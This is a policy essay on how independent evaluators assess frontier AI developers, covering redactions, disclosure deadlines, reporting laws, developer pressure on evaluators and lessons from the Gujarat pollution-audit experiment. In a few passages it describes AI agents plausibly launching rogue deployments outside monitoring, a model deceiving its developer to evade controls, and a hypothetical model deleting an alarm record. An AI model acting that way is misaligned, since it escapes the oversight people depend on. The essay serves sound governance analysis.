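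If Calder's training method is a trade secret that would be valuable to its rivals, that is a reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator who has promised confidentiality.

Developers are unlikely to admit that they want information withheld because it is embarrassing, so the evaluator has to infer the motive. The evaluator can check whether the developer publishes the same kind of information when it is flattering. If Calder advertised the token budget behind its best benchmark score, it can hardly call the budget a trade secret when the result is bad.

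Some details fall under more than one heading. If Calder's filters miss 60% of harmful requests, publishing that figure would embarrass Calder but also help attackers choose a target. The evaluator could give Calder 30 days to improve the filters, then publish the original figure whether or not they have improved, along with any new figure.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. This works well only if evaluators can share enough of the evidence.

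### METR's four tests for a redaction

METR has a method for judging the passages Anthropic removes from its own risk reports. It reads the full version and considers four things:

- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reason Anthropic gives in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redaction is a reasonable compromise between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
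- **Materiality:** whether the missing text matters to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Even when the stated reason for a redaction is true, for example because the passage contains a real trade secret, the passage might be so important to the argument that the public ought to have it.

The public version of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, and METR applied the tests to them in March 2026:

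| Test | METR's view of the five redactions |
|---|---|
| Scope | Five passages, each marked by a footnote |
| Justification | Four were for "intellectual property protection". One of these contained no intellectual property, but METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. The fifth was for "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security |
| Balance | Publishing any of the five would cost Anthropic something without doing much for public understanding, though Anthropic could release part of one passage at little cost |
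| Materiality | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

These criticisms are mild. The most practical one is that Anthropic could have released part of a passage it withheld, which suggests that developers should redact sentence by sentence rather than remove a whole passage because of one line.

A redaction can affect a reviewer's assessment and still be justified. In its October 2025 review of the report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR found that some of the redacted text affected its assessment. That text was about how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between models. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added a public summary, which disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic kept the estimate private. METR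 thought this was appropriate, and the summary at least let readers see what kind of evidence METR had used.

The tests don't cover information that was never in the report. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out information it had disclosed only in private correspondence about Opus 4.6. The problem is larger in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the report that relied on the staff survey. That report had no redactions, but it depended substantially on evidence that wasn't public, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published it. A developer could therefore avoid criticism by summarising its evidence vaguely instead of redacting it.

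METR also tells readers how much the redactions matter, in what it calls a redaction summary statement. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that METR had removed details of a checklist OpenAI filled in, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of this affected its conclusions.

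A statement like this takes one sentence, and without it readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a project's name or the main reason for the verdict. But the evaluator has to secure the right to publish it before knowing what the developer will want to remove.

### Research speed at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic had much more serious redactions. About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased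 models, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed. The published figures vary a lot:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
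| Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates METR's uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's recent progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

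METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but was much less sure about the 80% figure.

The published benchmark figures alone could support almost any answer from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about two partly because of other evidence, but Anthropic redacted the most informative parts of that evidence, citing the risk of helping competitors speed up.

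METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could discuss the benchmark trend and its overall conclusions. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same computing power as its methods improve), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table has gaps because METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they were meant to hide.

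The missing analysis of bottlenecks probably matters most for predicting what happens next. If research will soon run short of computing power or good ideas, a doubling may be temporary. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers can't check the analysis.

METR's four tests are meant for a developer's redactions to its own report, and here Anthropic was redacting METR's, but the tests are still useful. The scope was large, the justification is plausible, and the redactions were clearly material. The balance between the potential harm from publishing and the value to the public is harder to judge than in the Opus 4.6 report, because both are much greater.

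Anthropic's reason is also only partly about trade secrets. Helping its rivals would cost Anthropic money, but it could also harm everyone else if faster AI development is dangerous. The argument is probably both sincere and convenient for Anthropic, though people disagree about which.

The strongest reason to want another reader is that, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It would be easy to trust METR to report a single clear number, but ambiguous evidence calls for a second opinion, and Cotra's argument for making evidence about risk public applies especially strongly to it. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the same material under the same confidentiality terms and publish whether it reached the same conclusion as METR. This would take more of Anthropic's time but reveal nothing more to competitors.

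### A parliamentary committee asks for the rest

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR safety report. He gave the company a week to provide it or justify each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". She gave one general reason for all the redactions and no date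 for releasing any of the evidence.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this doesn't rule out showing them privately to a committee whose job is to scrutinise the risks.

Byrne's argument is stronger so far. Anthropic's stated concern is what competitors would learn, but they would see a confidential copy only if someone leaked it. Anthropic may reasonably fear a leak, since a committee has several members and staff and little experience guarding AI research, but White doesn't make that argument in the letter.

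Anthropic could offer the committee something short of a full copy of the report. A few members and a technical adviser could read it at Anthropic's office without taking copies away. Or Britain's AISI, which already works with Anthropic, could read it and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. AISI has the expertise, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation for its other work. Commons committees can formally demand documents but have few practical ways to punish a refusal. American committees have stronger powers, and Mowshowitz has backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

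### What software security does with deadlines

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker in private, sets a deadline for a fix and then publishes. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The deadline is essential because a company that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to fix it quickly.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker does so, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies handle reports of such flaws, normally publishes after 45 days.

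In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which company and product are affected and when the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. An AI evaluator could do almost the same. For example, it might announce on 10 March that it had sent Calder an adverse finding about hacking and would publish by 8 June. Calder would then find it much harder to suppress the finding, but for three months its customers might assume the problem was worse than it is.

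Weak safeguards fit this model fairly well. If an evaluator finds a prompt that gets around Calder's filters, Calder can often block it within days, and publishing the prompt afterwards does limited harm. But the same prompt may work on other companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed coordination centres that would pass reports of shared flaws to every affected developer.

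The comparison does not hold for the capability itself, because there may be no fix to announce after 90 days. A router maker can correct the faulty code and leave the rest of the router working. Calder can restrict who uses its model or add filters, but it has no reliable way to remove the model's skill at breaking into networks without also damaging its skill at programming and defence. If the weights are public, Calder cannot even impose those restrictions.

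Delaying publication can also use up time that defenders need. If open-weight models are six months behind Calder's, as AISI's 2025 estimate suggested they could be, a 90-day delay takes up half the time defenders have to prepare. The deadline for disclosing a capability should depend on how soon attackers are likely to have it, not on how long the developer needs to write a patch. The evaluator could publish the conclusion quickly and withhold the method until other models can do the same thing without that method.

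Project Zero can also publish without the software maker's consent, because it can usually test software that anyone can obtain. An evaluator with early access to a model often needs the developer's consent. If the developer has a right to redact secrets, it may be able to use that right to influence the rest of the report.

### Proposals for warning governments

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early-warning system for AI capabilities with both legitimate and harmful uses. Developers, evaluators and others who found evidence of such a capability would report it to a central coordinator, through voluntary or mandatory channels. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to the government agencies and companies best placed to analyse the danger and respond.

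With a coordinator, an evaluator with a finding about pathogens would need only one contact, instead of guessing which health, security or science agency to tell. The coordinator could also notice that three models from different companies had gained the same ability within a month, a pattern that a single evaluator might miss. But it would hold a collection of the most dangerous findings in the field, which would make it an obvious target for spies. It would also need a rule for what is noteworthy, or developers and evaluators might report everything to protect themselves.

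In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly wanted developers to report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society. Such a system can give different recipients different amounts of detail, which suits a finding whose method is too dangerous to publish.

A US executive order issued in October 2023 required companies developing the largest models to give the federal government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

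### The legal clocks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

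| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Calder's result would almost certainly not trigger California's reporting deadline, because a model that takes over a simulated network when told to has not caused an incident as the law defines it. That definition includes catastrophic harm that has happened and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out.

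SB 53 deals with capability findings mainly through publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send summaries to the state of its assessments of the risk from using models internally. The developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These redaction rules are close to METR's tests for scope and justification, but the law doesn't require an outside evaluator to judge balance or materiality.

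Neither law requires an outside evaluator to report a dangerous capability to the government, and there appears to be no such duty elsewhere. California must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so an evaluator could use that channel, but only to report such an incident. The EU's AI Act allows but does not require a panel of independent scientists to alert the European Commission to a model that may pose a serious risk. The Act gives this power to the panel, not to whoever tested the model.

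If the law required evaluators to report their findings to the government, developers might give them less access, and evaluators afraid of penalties might report every ambiguous score. A narrow duty would avoid much of this. It could apply only to confirmed findings above a published threshold, and only if the developer had not told the government within, say, three days. For now, an evaluator that wants the right to warn a government has to have it written into its contract before testing starts.

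## How developers can soften or stop an adverse finding

Calder, the invented developer, would probably accept a contract that let the evaluator warn the government, since the clause wouldn't affect it until there was something to warn about. It could still influence the evaluator's report in many ways, most of them before the evaluator has found anything.

### Nine points of influence

| Point | What Calder could do | An innocent reason for doing it |
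|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Pick a gentle one, or one without the right skills | The evaluator already knows Calder's systems |
| Payment or free computing | Pay well, or give tokens that it can withdraw | Testing is expensive |
| Scope | Ask for a test of hacking skill but not of the safeguards | A narrow question gets a clearer answer |
| Access | Offer only the commercial version | Wider access makes it easier to steal the model |
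| Time | Hand over the model three days before release | The final version wasn't ready earlier |
| Review of drafts | Dispute the verdict while claiming to correct facts | Drafts contain mistakes |
| Redaction | Remove the evidence that makes the verdict convincing | Some details would help attackers or rivals |
| Approval to publish | Refuse, or delay until the model is obsolete | The report may contain secrets |
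| Future work | Invite back only the evaluators it liked | Some evaluators are bad at their jobs |

Every row has an innocent reason, so an outsider who sees only what Calder did usually can't tell why.

Limits on scope, access and time are the hardest to notice, because they can prevent the evaluator from making a finding at all, so Calder has nothing to suppress. Redaction is easier to notice, since somebody at the evaluator knows what is missing.

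A developer that chooses its evaluator often also pays it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would put evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The payments still give Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Accenture's work helping businesses and governments deploy AI gives it another, because Anthropic is a leading developer.

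A fee can influence an evaluator even if the amount doesn't depend on the result. Suppose a developer, Calder, pays an evaluator $2 million a year and renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report but 50% of the time after an adverse one. An adverse finding then costs the evaluator an expected $800,000 in the next year (0.4 × $2 million). An evaluator that works for free has a similar problem if it needs the developer to invite it back.

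Donations are a less direct source of pressure. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These gifts were unrestricted, but an evaluator that gets nearly a third of its income from one developer's staff might still worry about how those donors would react to a harsh report on their employer. METR refuses donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction, though it uses a lot of free tokens from the companies.

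Money can also push an evaluator towards being too harsh. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the interpretability company Goodfire would assess it from the inside. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, which the public announcements don't disclose.

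### Correcting a draft without changing its verdict unfairly

An evaluator should want the developer to point out mistakes in the draft. Suppose Calder's engineers show from the logs that one of the network takeovers in the draft shouldn't count. The correction might change the verdict, but it rests on evidence that anyone with the logs could check. If Calder instead asks the evaluator to replace "took over the network" with "made progress on the network", it has supplied no evidence, and the new wording is less accurate.

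Evaluators can judge whether a change is legitimate by asking whether Calder's reason for it would persuade someone who didn't care how the report came out. This is a better test than whether the change helps Calder.

Even valid corrections can bias a report. Suppose a draft has ten errors, five that favor the developer and five that count against it. If the developer points out only the five that count against it, the evaluator will rightly fix those, and the finished report will be too favorable. The evaluator has done nothing dishonest, though the developer may have if it didn't look very hard for the other five. Readers can judge the effect of a developer's comments if the evaluator also publishes the original version, as METR did with its reviews of Anthropic's February 2026 reports.

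### METR's four-company pilot

METR's pilot assessment is the best-documented example of these pressures, mainly because METR described them itself. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, read their raw reasoning, and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the agents to get substantially better at this within months.

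METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. METR sent all four companies a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response, to fix inaccuracies or add information.

No company had a veto, but each could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved disclosures. A company could therefore have read its private report, disliked it and withdrawn, and the public wouldn't have been told why the company was missing.

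Silent exit can badly distort a report on a whole industry. Suppose each of four companies independently has a 20% chance of getting a private report so bad that it would rather leave. The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The companies that leave are the ones the public most needs to hear about. In METR's pilot, all four named companies stayed. A fifth company that joined and then left silently would not have been named, although nothing suggests there was one.

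The option to leave silently could have mattered even though none of the four companies used it, because METR had a reason to keep each company comfortable until that company had approved its disclosures. METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. For example, it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. One would expect roughly this from an evaluator that would be worse off if it lost access.

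The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgment subjective. A number of "interesting pieces of color supporting our key claims" were removed without a note.

METR's statement that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing can still be true, because a detail can matter to readers without changing the verdict. If Calder removed a log showing its model deleting the record of an alarm, the evaluator's verdict might stay the same, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model would probably have remembered the log better than the verdict.

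METR also left out some unflattering claims because, it said, each was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A careful editor would cut such claims about any company, so the omissions may have been proper. But if METR kept equally weak praise, the report would be too favourable even though every cut was justified. METR did not disclose how many claims it dropped or how it treated weak praise.

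METR said it left out some claims because they were weak and marginal. One reader, commenting on METR's announcement, wrote that METR had left out unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR did not say this, but it discussed the relationships and the omitted claims together, which makes a connection plausible.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier to get four competitors into one study. It also means that if one company's monitoring was much worse than the others', customers and regulators couldn't easily find out, and that company had less reason to improve.

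METR defended its work, saying "we stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations". It thought the pilot was an excellent step towards a form of assessment that others could repeat, but it wanted later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the evaluator and the public.

The defence is fairly convincing for the main conclusion. An evaluator that was mostly trying to please four AI companies would have been very unlikely to announce that their internal agents could plausibly go rogue, even on a small scale. The defence is less convincing for the details about each company, where the pressure was greatest and readers can see the least of what METR left out.

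### What companies could block before and after the pilot

METR called the lack of a company veto in the pilot a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. The terms have varied a lot:

| METR's work | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Informal pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Keep everything secret, since METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies |
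| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Review the report before publication; METR removed some details |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Leave silently before approving disclosures; redact non-public information; not veto the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part; Anthropic did neither |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that this had happened and whether it mattered |

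The early pilots gave the public almost no protection. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform release decisions, and that METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation. If METR had found something alarming, its non-disclosure agreements would have left the companies to decide whether to tell anyone else.

Sato, writing about the GPT-5 evaluation, thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public report that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". This argument is fair for a research collaboration, but it becomes weaker once governments and investors rely on such reports, because many of them won't know whether a report was intended as formal oversight.

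Developers' powers haven't shrunk steadily either. The review of October 2026 came months after the four-company pilot but still allowed a veto. That same month, six METR evaluators started work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, but it still redacted much of the evidence in METR's November assessment. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each report, even when the evaluator and developer are the same as last time.

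### Do companies replace auditors who give bad news?

A developer that can't change a report can choose a different evaluator next time. Companies have long been able to do the same with auditors, and accounting researchers have studied how often companies switch and whether switching works.

*Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) compared American companies that had received qualified opinions with companies that had received clean ones. Companies with qualified opinions were more likely to change auditors afterwards, but those that changed were no more likely to get a clean opinion the next year than those that kept their auditor.

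*Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) compares companies that dismissed their auditor after a first going-concern warning with companies that didn't. Dismissals were more common when the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit, was less independent of the company, owned more of its shares or knew less about governance. An auditor's risk of dismissal therefore seems to depend on who has the power to fire them, as well as on how bad the news is.

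Neither study shows that the departing auditors were right, and companies can have good reasons to switch auditors. A company in financial trouble may want a cheaper one. But the Belgian clients in Vanstraelen's study switched far more often when the warning was recent, which suggests the warning was often part of the reason.

Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, explained why a comparison like Chow and Rice's can miss successful opinion-shopping. Suppose 100 companies receive qualified opinions, and then 20 switch auditors and 80 stay. In each group, 60% get another qualified opinion the next year, so switching appears to make no difference. But suppose the 20 that switched had worse problems, and 80% of them would have received another qualified opinion if they had stayed. Then 16 would have received one, but only 12 did, so switching got four companies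 a better opinion.

Nobody can observe the report that a dismissed auditor would have written, so Lennox used data on British listed companies to estimate each company's chance of a modified report if it switched auditors and if it didn't. By these estimates, companies would have received modified reports more often if they had made the opposite decision. This implies that they were shopping successfully, sometimes by leaving an auditor and sometimes by keeping a lenient one. The conclusion depends on the model being right about reports that nobody wrote, but those reports are the right comparison for detecting shopping, and the simpler comparison leaves them out.

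AI developers can drop an evaluator more easily than these companies can drop an auditor. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to find another, because it needs audited accounts. Unless a law or contract requires an outside evaluation, Calder can dismiss its evaluator and hire no replacement. Calder has few capable evaluators to choose from, but each evaluator also has few other developers to turn to if Calder drops it.

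### Bias without any pressure

An evaluator can favour a developer without being asked to. People tend to accept evidence for a conclusion they want to be true and look harder for flaws in evidence against it. They usually don't notice themselves doing this, so they can be biased and still believe they are being fair.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that unconscious bias causes more bad audits than corruption does. In one of their experiments, professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting decisions at imaginary companies. Those playing the company's own auditor were about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though no real client was paying them. The difference would probably have been smaller if the accounts had been clearly right or wrong.

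AI evaluations are often ambiguous in this way. Under the opinion scheme described earlier, 16 successes in 50 tasks contradict Calder's claim about hacking, but 15 leave it unsettled. If one of the 16 used a questionable shortcut, whether an evaluator counts it might depend on whether they like or distrust Calder's staff, and they could give a respectable reason for either choice. Setting the rule for shortcuts before the test would help, though no rule covers every unusual run.

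Evaluators can be familiar with a developer through past jobs, possible future jobs, or friends. In METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's own disclosures. METR accurately answered "No" to a question in the standard AEF-1 checklist about whether staff work for the developer while evaluating it, but that question doesn't cover past jobs, possible future jobs, or friendships. Bak-Coleman also found that someone credited in the four-company report had previously left OpenAI, one of the companies it covered, and that the report's checklist didn't include this.

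These facts don't show that anyone changed a conclusion. Former employees know where a company's problems are likely to be, and a field this small would lose many of its best evaluators if it excluded them all. But scientific journals normally expect authors to disclose a recent job. PNAS, for example, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

### The dispute over METR's independence

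In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "such as METR" ongoing, employee-like access. He compared this to government supervisors sometimes working alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026) responded to the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluding that METR is not a meaningful check.

Gyges's most serious objection was that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR had disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It had also disclosed that it worked in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argued that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself.

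Gyges also doubted that METR is financially independent. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but they give it free tokens, which are what they sell, and Gyges estimated that the tokens it uses are worth millions of dollars. Gyges's argument about donations is weaker. A programme at the research organisation RAND gave METR $10 million, and the programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that RAND received the money on the understanding that it would go to METR, but admitted to having no proof.

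Because METR refuses payment, Anthropic can't cut METR's salaries after a bad report, as it could cut Accenture's fee. But Anthropic could still cut off METR's tokens and access, which would leave METR with much less to evaluate.

The other two objections are about power. METR told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't expel a government supervisor. Boero reports that Anthropic can't veto the embedded evaluators' conclusions, which partly addresses the concern about power, but Anthropic could still end their access after they publish.

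In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticized the whole field, describing billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move between all three. He applied METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. He asked readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies and a charity-funded group that judged their pollution.

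That comparison explains why outsiders are suspicious, but it can't show that a particular finding is wrong. METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold when the company maintained they hadn't. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish either finding. Readers still can't know what METR would have written about Anthropic if the two organisations had no ties.

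Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise in assessing frontier models and independence, meaning that they don't own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on expertise and takes no fee. Operational independence is harder for any embedded evaluator because it relies on the developer for access, information and sometimes workspace. Accenture is large enough that it shouldn't depend on one client, but Anthropic pays it for the work that is supposed to be independent. Anthropic's criteria don't cover friendships, which were Gyges's main concern.

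Beth Barnes, who founded METR, thinks that if a company limits which of an evaluator's staff get access, the evaluator should report the limit rather than refuse the work. If METR had refused every imperfect arrangement, the public would have learned nothing from the four-company pilot, and companies might have turned to evaluators with lower standards. But reporting a limit helps only if the evaluator is free to describe it and readers can tell how much it matters. If Calder let in everyone except the evaluator's best hacker, "Calder restricted staff access" would be true but would badly understate the problem.

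Gyges and Barnes disagree less than they seem to. METR can act as a well-informed witness even if it can't do a banking supervisor's job. Barnes's position makes sense for a witness, but much less for a supervisor, who should be able to insist on access. Amodei's comparison with banking blurred the two roles, and anyone who expects METR's reports to stop Anthropic from doing something will be disappointed.

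## Rules that protect evaluators who report bad news

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money and access needs rules that reduce that dependence. The best evidence about such rules comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, factories in Gujarat that were likely to pollute heavily had to send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Most hired a private auditor. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

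Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they picked at random:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
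- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Reporting was worse for particulates, where auditors put 7% of plants over the limit when 59% were, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, which suggests that the rules caused the improvement rather than a better group of auditors.

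Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The average fall also depends on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

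The most polluting plants had the most to lose from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. There is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the others, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They warn that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the engineers doing the repeat checks started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

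The old system already had safeguards. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, needed a new certificate every two years, and could lose it for filing false reports. These rules achieved little while the plants chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, depending on the year, 34 or 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more evaluators qualified to test their models, which makes random assignment less effective. Suppose five evaluators can test for hacking, but one is part-owned by a rival of Calder, the invented developer, and another is busy. A lottery among the other three gives Calder a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite. That is much better than letting Calder choose, although Calder could try to stay friendly with all three.

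For dangerous pathogens, there may be only one suitable team, which would make a lottery pointless. A public body could still appoint the team and set the terms, so that Calder at least couldn't reject it.

Repeat checks should work better for AI in one respect, because a second team can test exactly the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change between visits. But a 20% chance of a check is too low when there are so few evaluations. At that rate, a Gujarat auditor who made 15 visits a year would have a 96% chance of facing at least one check that year, while an evaluator with two jobs would have only a 36% chance. AI evaluators should probably expect a check on every important finding.

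Bonuses for accuracy are the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat the repeat reading was a good measure of the truth, but two AI evaluators can use equally weak setups and agree on a score that is far too low. Paying them to agree would reward this, so a better rule would pay the second team for any reproducible success that the first team missed. Even that works only for measurable capabilities, since no repeat test can settle whether a risk is "very low".

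Better reports cut pollution only because the regulator punished the worst offenders. If no authority acts on adverse findings about AI, honest evaluators may inform the public better without making it much safer.

### Who could pay instead of the developer

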